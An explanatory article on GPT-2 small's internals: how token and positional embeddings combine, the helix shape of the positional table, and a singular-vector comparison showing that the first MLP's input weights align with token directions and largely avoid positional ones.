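# Token and positional directions in the input weights of transformer MLPs

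## How a GPT-2 layer receives token and position information

A transformer language model predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. It holds a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its layers update these vectors in turn. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector starts as the sum of one vector for the token and another for its position in the sequence, and every later layer works from that sum.

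About two thirds of the weights in each layer belong to a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP starts by multiplying the vector by a matrix of learned weights. That matrix could respond mainly to the text part of the sum, mainly to the position part, or to both. A comparison of singular vectors suggests that in GPT-2's first MLP, it responds very little to position.

### From text to a sum of two vectors

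GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave the model a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, the most it can process at once. They trained it in four sizes. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

Yedidia, in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, uses the prompt "Hello my name is Adam" as an example. A special start token takes position 0, "Hello" takes position 1, "my" 2, "name" 3, "is" 4 and "Adam" 5. For "name" the model looks up two rows of 768 numbers. One comes from the token embedding E, a table with a row for each vocabulary item, and the other is row 3 of the positional embedding P, a table with a row for each of the 1,024 positions. It adds them number by number:

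x = E(name) + P(3)

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, gives the same formula in matrix form for the first GPT model, whose design GPT-2 largely follows. The sum does not show how much of a given number came from each table.

The model needs P because attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, compares vectors without regard to their order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which had no recurrence or convolution to track token order, and so added "positional encodings" to the token vectors. These were fixed sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. A learned table gave nearly identical results, but the paper chose the waves because they might extend to texts longer than any in training.

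The GPT models use the learned table. Training sets all 786,432 numbers in P along with the other weights, and anyone with the model file can read them without running the model. P has only 1,024 rows, one per position, so the model cannot take an input longer than 1,024 tokens.

### One layer, step by step

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. A vector added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so E(name) and P(3) can remain in the stream long after the first layer.

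Before attention, GPT-2 makes a normalised copy of the vector. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write layer normalisation as

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the 768 numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation (a tiny constant, ε, prevents division by zero). It then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, γ, and adds a learned offset, β. GPT-2 normalises only the copy of the stream that enters each block, so the stream itself remains a plain sum. The original transformer instead normalised the stream itself after every addition.

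Attention comes next. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, and each head turns the normalised vector at every position into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers apiece. To update "name", a head takes the dot product of its query with the keys at positions 0 to 3, divides by √64, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A mask blocks later positions. The head then averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix maps the combined results of all heads back to 768 numbers. The model adds these to the stream:

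x′ = x + Attention(LN₁(x))

A second normalisation, with its own γ and β, prepares the input of the MLP:

h = GELU(W_in · LN₂(x′) + b_in)

x″ = x′ + W_out · h + b_out

The input weights, W_in, expand 768 numbers to 3,072. GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) acts on each value separately, sending strongly negative values almost to zero and leaving large positive ones nearly unchanged. W_out brings the result back to 768 numbers, and the second layer receives x″.

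| Matrix | Size in GPT-2 small | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| E | 50,257 × 768 | supplies a vector for each token |
| P | 1,024 × 768 | supplies a vector for each position |
| W_in | 3,072 × 768 | turns the MLP's input into 3,072 values |
| W_out | 768 × 3,072 | turns those values into an addition to the stream |

### What reaches a single neuron

Stolfo and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 3,072 entries in the MLP's hidden vector. Row k of W_in holds the input weights of neuron k. It has 768 numbers, as does the residual stream, so it is a direction in the same space. The neuron's value before GELU is the dot product of this row with the input, plus a bias. The value is high when the input points along the row, near the bias when the two are nearly perpendicular, and low when they point in opposite directions.

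A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. If A stands for what attention has written at this position, and normalisation is left aside for a moment, then for a token t at position i

w_k · x′ = w_k · E(t) + w_k · P(i) + w_k · A

Suppose the three parts for some neuron are 1.2 from the token, −0.3 from the position and 0.4 from attention, which add up to 1.3. If the same token appears at another position, the token part is still 1.2. If the position part there is 0.5 and the attention part is unchanged, the total rises to 2.1 because of position alone. Elhage and colleagues derive a similar expansion for a one-layer transformer, with one term for the current token and one for each attention head. Their expansion has no position term because their models, unlike GPT-2, keep positional vectors out of the residual stream.

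The input can still be split into token, position and attention parts after normalisation, though less simply. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear, and Stolfo and colleagues fold both into the weights: they multiply each column of W_in by the matching entry of γ, move β into the bias, and subtract each row's average from that row. That leaves the division by the standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector, including position, but scales all three parts by the same factor.

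Studying W_in without folding in γ can give a wrong estimate of how strongly the MLP responds to position. The actual response is weaker than this estimate if γ is small in the coordinates where the positional vectors are large, and stronger if γ is large there.

The attention part can carry position too. P enters the queries and keys, so it affects which earlier tokens a head attends to. It also enters the values, so a head can copy part of another token's positional vector into the stream. The three-way split therefore separates the input by how it reached the MLP, and a neuron whose row is perpendicular to every row of P may still vary with position through A.

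### Shared weights and position-invariant output

People who say that an MLP "treats all positions alike" may mean either of two things, and only one of them is in doubt.

Each layer applies the same MLP weights at every position. Vaswani and colleagues describe the feed-forward network as applied to each position "separately and identically", and the review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) writes this as row i of FFN(X) equals FFN(x_i), where X is the whole sequence of vectors and x_i is the vector at position i. The MLP at position 3 receives information from position 2 only through earlier attention. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example in which a small network receives the same vector of ones at three positions and returns the same output at each.

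That demonstration depends on identical inputs, but GPT-2's first MLP receives different inputs for the same token at different positions. The vector for "name" contains P(3) at position 3 and P(300) at position 300, so the MLP may give different outputs. An MLP is position-invariant if it gives the same output for the same content at every position, and nothing in the architecture guarantees this. Training could produce a row of W_in that points along a direction in which P changes steadily from the first position to the last. The corresponding neuron would track position, even though its weights are the same at every position.

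So position-invariance is an empirical question, and the formula for a single neuron shows that the quantity to measure is how much the position term w_k · P(i) varies across the 1,024 positions. If the term has the same value at every position, even a nonzero one, it acts as an extra bias, and the neuron's value does not depend on position through this term.

GELU then determines how much a difference in a neuron's pre-activation affects its output. If the token and attention parts bring the pre-activation to −5, a shift of 0.3 in either direction leaves the output at practically zero. If they bring it to 0, the same shifts move the output to about 0.19 or −0.11. Weak sensitivity in W_in is therefore good evidence that an MLP responds little to position, but it doesn't directly measure the output.

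### Singular value decomposition

W_in has 3,072 rows, and checking them against P one by one gives no quick picture of the matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition does. It writes any matrix M as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and Σ holds a list of gains, the singular values, from largest to smallest. Multiplying a vector by M then amounts to three steps for each direction. Take the dot product of the input with a column of V, multiply it by the matching gain, and write the result along the matching column of U. The columns of V are the right singular vectors, and they show which inputs the matrix amplifies and which it nearly discards.

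The 2 by 2 matrix with rows (3, 4) and (−0.8, 0.6) has right singular vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matrix by (0.6, 0.8) gives (5, 0), so an input along this direction becomes five times as long and affects only the first output. Multiplying the matrix by (−0.8, 0.6) gives (0, 1), so an input along this direction keeps its length and affects only the second output.

Now let the token vector be (0.6, 0.8), and let the positional vector be (−0.8, 0.6) at one position and its negative at another. The two sums, (−0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.2), differ in both coordinates, but the matrix maps them to (5, 1) and (5, −1). The first coordinate of the output depends only on the token, so it is the same at both positions.

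The second output, however, depends only on position. If the two rows were neurons, one would respond purely to position, even though the matrix as a whole would have five times as much gain in the token direction as in the position direction. Singular vectors show which directions a matrix amplifies most overall, but a direction with low gain still affects the output.

The decomposition of W_in gives 768 input directions in the residual stream, each paired with a pattern across the 3,072 neurons. The rows of E and P are vectors that enter the stream, and decomposing either matrix gives the directions along which its rows have the largest sum of squared components. All three matrices have 768 columns, so their right singular vectors lie in the same space and can be compared.

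Stolfo and colleagues used the method on the matrix that turns GPT-2's final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The singular values dropped sharply to near zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. A layer's output along the last dozen or so directions therefore has almost no direct effect on the scores.

### How rotary encodings differ

Many later models use rotary position embedding instead of a table like P. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. These models add nothing to the token vector at the input. They bring in position inside attention, by rotating the queries and keys and leaving the values unchanged (*Translution*, 2025).

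The rotation works on pairs of coordinates, each with its own value of θ. For each pair, the model rotates the query at position m by mθ and the key at position n by nθ. This leaves the length of each vector unchanged and changes the angle between them by (m − n)θ, so position affects their dot product only through the difference m − n (*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, 2026). A query at position 5 and a key at position 3 therefore get the same score as the same query and key would at positions 105 and 103.

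In the first MLP of a rotary model, the neuron's sum loses its middle term, leaving w_k · E(t) and w_k · A. Elhage and colleagues describe rotary attention as putting no positional information into the residual stream, which is true of the encoding itself. Attention's output can still vary with position, because the attention weights depend on distance and because the mask lets a token at position 300 draw on far more predecessors than a token at position 3. But since these models have no P to decompose, researchers can't directly compare W_in with positional directions as they can in GPT-2, and have to look for position in the vectors the model produces as it runs.

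## Where the token and positional embeddings of GPT-2 lie

Adding two vectors can lose information. Suppose "cat" has the vector (2, 1), "dog" has (1, 1), and two positions have the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0). "Cat" at the first position and "dog" at the second both give (3, 1), so no later layer could distinguish them.

A third coordinate solves this. If the tokens are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the positions are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2), the sums are (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The first two numbers give the token and the third gives the position, as if the two vectors were placed side by side. The position vectors can lie along any direction perpendicular to the token vectors, not just a coordinate axis, and a dot product with that direction returns the position part alone.

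GPT-2 has about 51 million combinations of token and position, but in 768 dimensions two of them are unlikely to give exactly the same sum of embeddings. Reading the token or the position alone from that sum is harder. If token and positional embeddings vary along the same directions, a matrix row that responds to one will also respond to the other.

### How many directions each table uses

The singular values of P fall quickly, and its top 30 right singular vectors capture most of the table. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, ran the same decomposition on GPT-2 and on BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. GPT-2's table needed the fewest directions to reach a given share of the total.

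They also tested how well a linear model could recover position from the first 512 rows of each table and identify which of two positions came later.

| Positional table | Average error, in positions | Wrong order for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (learned) | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| RoBERTa (learned) | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| BERT (learned) | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| Sine and cosine waves (fixed) | 0.0 | 5.08% |

Wang and Chen think BERT and RoBERTa can work with only rough information about which tokens are nearby, because they have context on both sides. The GPT-2 result also matters for MLPs because a linear regression has the same form as a neuron before GELU. A row of W_in pointing in the right direction could therefore read position from P to within about one place, at least with no token vector added.

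The token embedding matrix E, by contrast, has a few strong directions, but much of its variation lies in hundreds of weaker ones. In *How Does Attention Help?*, Seddik (2026) subtracted the mean token vector from every row of GPT-2's E and found roughly 10 to 30 singular values well above the rest. The others form a nearly flat bulk, close to what random-matrix theory predicts for noise. Two of the strong directions separate tokens that begin with a space from tokens that do not.

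### Where the two tables overlap

To compare the tables, take each right singular vector v_j of E and project it onto the positional subspace, here the top 30 right singular vectors of P. If Π is the matrix that does the projection, the overlap is

overlap_j = v_jᵀ Π v_j

The overlap is 0 if v_j is perpendicular to the subspace and 1 if v_j lies inside it. The 768 overlaps add up to 30 because the vectors v_j form a complete set of perpendicular directions. Their average is therefore 30/768, or about 0.04, whatever the weights are, so we can learn about the model only from how the total is distributed among the v_j.

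In GPT-2 small, much of the size of the positional embeddings P lies along the last singular vectors of the token embeddings E, the directions in which token vectors extend least. The leading directions of E likewise align with the weakest directions of P. The two tables can't be exactly perpendicular, because E extends to some degree into all 768 dimensions, but the parts that hold most of their size are nearly perpendicular.

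Individual token and positional vectors are also nearly orthogonal. The average cosine between them is about 0.05. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports a maximum of 0.15, which occurs for a "glitch token", a vocabulary item on which the model behaves strangely. Low cosines would be common even if training had done nothing to separate the tables, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. The concentration of P on the weakest directions of E is much harder to attribute to chance.

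### Position in about 40 coordinates

The leading directions of P are also sparse. Their large entries fall in roughly 40 of the 768 coordinates, and the positional vectors stay close to zero in most of the others. Token vectors tend to vary less in these coordinates than in the rest. Adding a row of E to a row of P is therefore fairly close to concatenating them.

Subspaces can be perpendicular without being sparse. Rotating every vector in the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, could spread position over all 768 coordinates. This would leave every dot product unchanged, so the attention and MLP calculations would work as before. But layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, so the rotation would change its effect. That may partly explain the sparsity, but this is a guess.

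Because the positional embeddings are concentrated in a few coordinates, the LayerNorm gains γ can reduce them while leaving most of the token vector alone. The gains in GPT-2 small's first layer are lower in those coordinates, so a comparison that leaves γ out of W_in would tend to overstate the first MLP's response to position.

The positional subspace overlaps heavily with the last directions of E and slightly with the first few. The slight overlap would be absent if tokens and positions occupied entirely separate directions. The same coordinates suggest an explanation for it.

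The mean token vector probably accounts for much of the overlap between the token and positional subspaces. It is unusually long, so without centring, the first singular vector of E points almost exactly along it. Many of the position-heavy coordinates also have a large average value across tokens, even though the tokens differ little there, so the mean token vector lies partly in the positional subspace. If this is the cause, subtracting the mean before decomposing E should remove most of the overlap. This would lose no information about which token is present, since all tokens share the mean.

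### The helix

Yedidia, in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied principal component analysis (PCA) to P. PCA subtracts the average row and finds the directions in which the rows vary most. In GPT-2 small, three directions explain about 90% of the variance, and the positions plotted along them trace a helix, which a simple formula can approximate:

p(i) ≈ (r cos ωi, r sin ωi, ci)

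Here r is the radius, ω sets how fast the curve turns, and c sets how far it advances with each position. The squared distance between two positions is

|p(i) − p(j)|² = 2r²(1 − cos ω(i − j)) + c²(i − j)²

which depends only on how far apart they are. One rotation and one shift move every position back by the same number of places, so an attention head could look back three tokens with the same weights at position 10 or position 900. Readers of Yedidia's post proposed this as the reason for the helix.

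Points on a straight line could also be evenly spaced, but they could not all be at similar distances from the origin, because a line crosses a sphere at most twice. A curve can hold many well-spaced points within a limited range of distances. This makes the helix plausible, but it doesn't show that training had to produce one.

Attention does use a pattern of this kind. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the scores of GPT-2's first attention layer into six terms, two of which depend on position alone. One rises steadily towards later positions and the other oscillates. Together they favour nearby tokens. In ordinary web text, the measured attention of one head at position 500 closely matched the prediction from these two terms. Another head's attention differed from the prediction because matches between tokens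 dominated its scores.

*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows a helix in a network without MLPs, so attention is enough to produce one. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) examines theoretically which encoding best reproduces the differences between the words that tend to occur at each position. On a synthetic corpus with 32 positions, a three-dimensional encoding reduced the mismatch by 99.8% relative to sine and cosine waves. This supports the idea that position can be encoded in few dimensions, but the corpus is far simpler than GPT-2's training text.

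Three dimensions capture only part of P. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) plots GPT-2's intermediate vectors along six principal components and finds a clear positional pattern in all 15 pairs of components. About the first 100 positions also deviate from the main curve in OpenAI's models, and Yedidia got a cleaner helix after removing them.

Positions 0 and 1023 are outliers. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that a lack of training explains position 1023. It is the last position in the context, so training probably never scored the model's prediction there. No later token can attend to it either, so its vector would have received no training signal.

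### Why stable lengths matter

After about position 100, the positional vectors in GPT-2 small have lengths of around 3.35. Gibson finds similarly stable lengths in the medium and large models. This stability matters because the divisor in layer normalisation can vary with position even if the token and positional vectors are perpendicular.

Leaving out ε, the squared divisor before the first attention layer is

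σ² = Var(E(t)) + Var(P(i)) + 2 Cov(E(t), P(i))

where the variances and the covariance run over the 768 coordinates. Kamoda and colleagues found that Var(P(i)) is nearly constant except at the first and last positions. The average size of the covariance was 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token vector. For a given token, the divisor is therefore almost the same at most positions.

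Gibson writes the same result in terms of length:

|E(t) + P(i)| ≈ √(|E(t)|² + C²)

where C is the typical length of a positional vector. For a token vector of length 4 and C = 3.35, the sum has length 5.22. If another position had a vector twice as long, the sum would have length 7.80, and normalisation would make the token part a third smaller there. A cosine of 0.05 between the two vectors, by contrast, would change the length of the sum by only about 2%. Even the maximum of 0.15 would change it by about 7%.

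Position 0 is the main exception. Its positional vector has far higher variance than those of other positions, so normalisation shrinks the token part much more there. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this helps attention heads use the first token as an "attention sink", a place to put attention when no other token is useful.

In GPT-2 small, the normalisation divisor before the first MLP stays fairly close to 1.2. Stable lengths at the input don't guarantee this, because attention adds its own output before the MLP.

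### Which features recur in other models

Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in the positional embeddings of all but OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL. Stanford's helices were less regular and had more loops than OpenAI's. The two groups of models had different training data, but nobody has established that this caused the difference.

Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared cosines between positional vectors in a wider set of models. In all sizes of GPT-2, similarity rises and falls repeatedly as the distance between positions grows. The smaller versions of Galactica, a model trained on academic papers, show similar waves, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version comes closer to a simple decline. Among the OPT models, which were trained on general text, only the 350-million-parameter model has a periodic pattern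 like GPT-2's. The smallest OPT model and the larger ones lack it, so size alone does not explain the pattern.

The pattern of similarity also seems to depend on the training data. Luo and Love found different waves in CodeParrot, a GPT-2-style model trained on Python code. In GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles, similarity fell weakly over the first 450 tokens or so, dipped below zero and then returned to zero. Since the peaks do not line up across models, they are unlikely to reflect a common structure in text, such as the length of a sentence.

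The positional vectors in four versions of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, also form a low-dimensional code. They occupy far fewer directions than the word vectors and vary mainly in pairs of waves at different frequencies. Wang and Chen found that BERT's positional vectors occupy many more directions, so even low dimensionality is not universal.

The sparse coordinates may be more specific to GPT-2. In *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, Halvdansson (2025) trained an 89-million-parameter model on short children's stories. Its positional vectors changed gradually from one position to the next, but their entries had a roughly bell-shaped distribution instead of concentrating in a few coordinates. RoBERTa's positional vectors have a narrower kind of concentration. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports that coordinate 588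 holds the largest value in 99.8% of them from the fourth position onwards. In BERT, only the first position has such outliers.

### Separable inputs can still mix

When token and positional embeddings are nearly perpendicular, a layer can easily respond to the token and ignore the position, but it doesn't have to. In the three-coordinate example, the row (2, 1, 0) depends only on the token. The row (1, 0, 1) adds one token coordinate to the position coordinate. It gives 3 for both "cat" at the first position and "dog" at the second, so its output again fails to distinguish them, even though token and position use separate coordinates.

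In GPT-2's first layer, the singular vectors of W_in align mainly with the leading directions of E, while those of the attention query and key weights align with leading directions of both the token and positional embedding tables.

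## What the singular vectors of the MLP input weights show

Comparing the right singular vectors of W_in with those of E and P shows whether the first MLP amplifies the directions along which tokens differ, the directions along which positions differ, or both. This comparison uses only the weights.

### Computing the overlaps

Before the decomposition, W_in must have one row per neuron and one column per coordinate of the stream, 3,072 by 768. The Hugging Face library, a common source of GPT-2's weights, stores the transpose. *Deep Dive Into GPT-2* lists the MLP's input layer, c_fc, as a Conv1D layer. Conv1D layers store their weights as inputs by outputs, here 768 by 3,072. The right singular vectors of that matrix have one entry per neuron, 3,072 in all, so code that compares them with E stops with an error. With attention matrices, the wrong orientation causes no error. A query matrix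 is 768 by 768, so the code still runs but compares the matrix's outputs with the embedding tables.

Next, fold the centring and gain of layer normalisation into the weights. In the matrix form that Kamoda and colleagues use for attention, the result for the MLP is

W̃ = W_in · diag(γ) · (I − 11ᵀ/768)

where **1** is a column of 768 ones and γ is the gain of the normalisation just before the MLP. The right singular vectors of W̃ therefore refer to the stream before normalisation, as the rows of E and P do. One of them is always the direction in which all 768 coordinates are equal. Its singular value is 0, because normalisation removes that component from every input.

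E and P also need centring, which means averaging each coordinate over all the rows of the table and subtracting the result. Layer normalisation instead averages the 768 numbers within one vector. The average positional vector only acts as a bias. The average token vector dominates the leading singular vector of an uncentred E, so a large overlap between W_in and that singular vector may only mean that the MLP responds to what all tokens share.

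After decomposing the three matrices, take each right singular vector v_i of W̃ and each right singular vector u_j of P, and compute

O_ij = (v_i · u_j)²

Two directions at an angle of 60 degrees have a dot product of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.25. Squaring the dot product also makes its sign irrelevant, since a singular vector and its negative are equally valid. The result is a 768 by 768 table in which every row and every column sums to 1. Repeating the calculation with E gives a second table. Each table can be plotted as a heatmap, with the strongest directions at the top and on the left, to show which parts of the two matrices being compared align.

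Two random directions have an expected overlap of 1/768, or 0.0013. Individual overlaps vary widely, and about one in twenty will exceed 0.005 by chance. The table has 589,824 cells, so nearly 30,000 would exceed 0.005 even if training had no effect. Scattered dark cells therefore mean little, but a dark band across the whole table is unlikely to arise by chance.

A random direction has an expected overlap of 30/768, or 3.9%, with the 30-dimensional positional subspace. The standard deviation is about one percentage point, so an overlap of 0.5% or 10% would stand out. MLP weights start as random numbers, so these chance levels also describe W_in before training.

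Individual singular vectors can be unreliable even when the overall pattern is reliable. If two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their vectors are equally valid singular vectors. If the values are nearly equal, a slight change to the matrix can rotate one vector into the other. Most singular values of E lie in a nearly flat part of the spectrum, where comparing groups of neighbouring directions is safer than asking which token direction matches, say, the 400th direction of W_in. Blurring the heatmap slightly has a similar effect because it averages neighbouring cells.

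### An example with three neurons

Consider an MLP with three neurons and a residual stream of three coordinates. Tokens vary along the first two axes and position varies along the third. The rows of W_in are

(2, 0, 0)

(0, 1, 0)

(1, 1, 0.1)

The squares of all nine weights add up to 7.01, and the third column, which corresponds to position, contributes 0.01 of this, or 0.14%. Its share would be 33% if the weights had no preferred direction. The singular values are about 2.30, 1.30 and 0.07, and the last right singular vector points almost exactly along the position axis, with an overlap of 0.998. In a heatmap against P, the strongest positional direction would line up with the weakest direction of W_in, so the dark cell would lie at one end of the antidiagonal.

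Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the third neuron respond to position nine times as strongly, and nearly as strongly as it responds to either token axis. Position's share of the squared weight rises to 10%. But the order of the singular vectors shows little of this change. The heatmap looks much the same, and the last singular vector still has an overlap of 0.81 with the position axis.

For GPT-2, the corresponding share is

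share = Σ s_i² · overlap_i / Σ s_i²

where s_i is the i-th singular value of W̃ and overlap_i is the squared length of v_i's projection onto the positional subspace. A direction with a gain of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a direction with a gain of 1. Chance is again 3.9% for the top 30 directions.

### The first MLP

In the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the overlap with E lies mostly along the diagonal. The directions that W_in amplifies most are close to the leading directions of the token embeddings, and those it amplifies least are close to the weakest token directions. The overlap with P lies mostly along the antidiagonal, so the leading positional directions are close to those that W_in amplifies least, and the directions it amplifies most are close to ones that P hardly uses.

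One would expect this pattern from an MLP that processes "name" in much the same way at position 3 and position 300. Random weights would spread both overlaps evenly over their heatmaps, and an MLP that used token and position equally would have dark cells near the top left of both. So training has made W_in more aligned with the token embeddings, and W_in has comparatively little gain in the directions where the positional embeddings are large.

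The heatmaps show the order and alignment of the singular vectors but not the singular values, so they don't show how little the weights respond to the lowest-ranked directions. They also appear to use the raw weights and embedding tables, without the normalisation gain or centring. Omitting centring mainly affects the first row or column of the comparison with E. Omitting the gain could matter more, because P occupies so few coordinates.

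### The attention weights of the same layer

The first attention layer takes the same token and positional vectors as input, but its query and key matrices line up with the very top directions of P. The query, key and value matrices all line up with the leading directions of E. This fits their roles in attention. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, and distance is useful for that. Values supply the content the head copies, which usually depends more on the earlier token's identity than on its position.

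The text accompanying the heatmaps describes the output projection, which maps the heads' results back to the residual stream, as both aligned and anti-aligned with P. Both can't be true, so the overlaps would need to be recomputed before anyone relies on them. Only the output side of this matrix lies in the residual stream. The input side also has 768 entries, but they are 12 blocks of 64, one for each head, so comparing them with E or P would be meaningless.

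Kamoda and colleagues went beyond singular vectors and computed what the query and key weights do with actual rows of E and P. An attention score is a product of two sums, one for the current token and one for an earlier token, plus a bias on the query side. Multiplying it out gives six terms:

- the current token with the earlier token;
- the current position with the earlier position;
- the current position with the earlier token;
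- the current token with the earlier position;
- the earlier token alone;
- the earlier position alone.

They measured how much each term matters by subtracting it from the scores and calculating how far the attention weights moved. Four terms had relatively large effects, and the two that combine a token with a position had smaller ones. So the heads respond to both kinds of information but mostly match tokens with tokens and positions with positions. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2-small*, which also splits the scores by hand, finds that the current token can somewhat change how strongly a head favours recent positions, but that the general shape of this preference is the same for every token in all heads except head 5.

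Head 7's token scores distinguished common pairs of adjacent tokens with an average AUROC of 0.88 across the vocabulary, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". When the current token is "iens", the pieces with the highest token scores in this head include " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues also found that the term for the earlier token alone is higher for rare tokens. Its rank correlation with token frequency was −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1.

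A similar calculation would be simpler for the MLP, because a neuron's value before GELU contains no products of tokens and positions. But errors in σ, the normalisation divisor, matter more than they do for attention. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2-small* used average values for the divisor and got attention scores that were consistently 0.5 to 1 too low in one example. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the attention weights that softmax produces, so much of that error disappears. The same error in a neuron's value before GELU would change the neuron's output.

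### From weak directions to a weak response

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) plotted the 100 smallest singular values of the MLP weights in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and found that the matrices have full rank. W_in therefore sends no input direction to zero, not even the weakest. Folding in the centring step removes only the all-ones direction, so differences between positional vectors still reach the hidden layer unless they lie entirely along that direction. The same paper found that a linear model can recover features of the residual stream, including random directions, from the MLP's hidden activations.

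How much the neurons change with position depends on the gain along P's directions and the distance between the positional vectors. In the three-neuron example with a positional weight of 0.1, suppose the third coordinate runs from −10 at the first position to 10 at the last, while the token coordinates are always 0 or 1. The third neuron's value then changes by 2 from the first position to the last, which equals the largest change any switch of tokens can cause, even though position accounts for 0.14% of the matrix's squared weight.

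A direct comparison would put the tables themselves through the weights:

position response = average over i of |W̃(P(i) − P̄)|²

token response = average over t of |W̃(E(t) − Ē)|²

where P̄ and Ē are the average rows. The ratio of the two takes account of the gain and of the size of the vectors, and it doesn't depend on any ordering of singular vectors.

Vector length matters a good deal in GPT-2. Most positional vectors have a length of around 3.35. A random W̃ would amplify positional and token vectors about equally. As an illustration, if positional vectors kept this length after centring and centred token vectors had a length of 4, position would cause 41% of the variation that the two embeddings produce in the neurons. This is much higher than 3.9% because nearly all of P's length lies in a few directions, while that of the tokens is spread over hundreds.

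If training reduced the positional subspace's share of the squared weight from 3.9% to 1% and spread the rest evenly, position would still cause about 15% of the variation. The share would have to fall to about 0.06% for position to cause only 1%. The true response to position is probably lower than these estimates, which assume an even spread, because W_in has its largest gains where tokens vary most. Still, the response could be noticeable even with a share well below chance, and the heatmaps do not show the share.

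The average can also hide individual neurons that depend on position. If ten of the 3,072 rows lay entirely in the positional subspace and the rest were orthogonal to it, the subspace would account for about 0.3% of the squared weight, assuming rows of equal length. The matrix as a whole would look highly insensitive to position, even though ten of its neurons were purely positional.

The token side of the comparison does not account for token frequency. E has one row for each vocabulary item, so a decomposition gives "the" the same weight as a fragment that almost never appears. In real text, a few hundred common tokens make up much of what the MLP receives. Weighting each row by how often its token occurs would bring the token response closer to the model's response in use, and might change the order of the token directions.

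### One finding or two

The two heatmaps show that W_in follows E and avoids P. These findings are not fully separate evidence, because the leading directions of P lie on the trailing directions of E. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2-small* confirms this overlap with a different method. It ranked the 768 coordinates by how strongly P uses them and projected each one onto the singular vectors of E. The 50 or so most positional coordinates fell almost entirely on the 100 or so weakest token directions.

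If W_in had exactly the same right singular vectors as E, in the same order, its overlap with P would be identical to E's, including the antidiagonal. The second heatmap would then add no information to the first. Training could have produced this overlap by aligning W_in with the token directions, without separately pushing it away from the positional directions.

The real alignment is looser than that, so the heatmap for P could contain additional information. A fairer test would use the 100 weakest token directions. About half of the space they span is positional, and the other half contains little of either table. If W_in has the same gain on both halves, it amplifies directions in proportion to how much tokens vary along them. If its gain is clearly lower on the positional half, training has suppressed position in particular. A higher gain on that half would suggest that the MLP uses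 position more than its token alignment predicts, even if P still ranks near the bottom.

### What attention adds before the MLP

Besides E and P, the MLP's input includes what attention has already written to the residual stream. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* finds that six of the 12 first-layer heads in GPT-2 small share a positional pattern, with attention fading exponentially over about 50 tokens. Their combined output, which is much of what attention writes in that layer, is close to a weighted list of the previous 50 tokens that mostly ignores word order.

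*Positional kernels of attention heads* traces this summary into the MLP. It holds the current token fixed at " the", treats the softmax denominators as constant, and multiplies the six heads' combined output by each neuron's input weights. Each earlier token then contributes an amount that depends on the token, scaled according to its distance from the current token. Around 100 of the 3,072 neurons have at least one token with a contribution above 5, a threshold chosen to give a manageable number of examples. Most of these neurons respond to a topic, a language or a tone. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, with British spellings raising its value and American spellings lowering it. In neuron 1121, an opening bracket adds 1 and a closing bracket subtracts 1.

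These neurons depend on the preceding tokens, but hardly on the current token's position in the document. The heads' attention pattern shifts with the current token, so a British spelling ten tokens back gets about the same weight at position 200 as at position 800. This supports the view that the first MLP mostly handles content, and the evidence comes from the attention part of the input, which the overlaps with E and P leave out.

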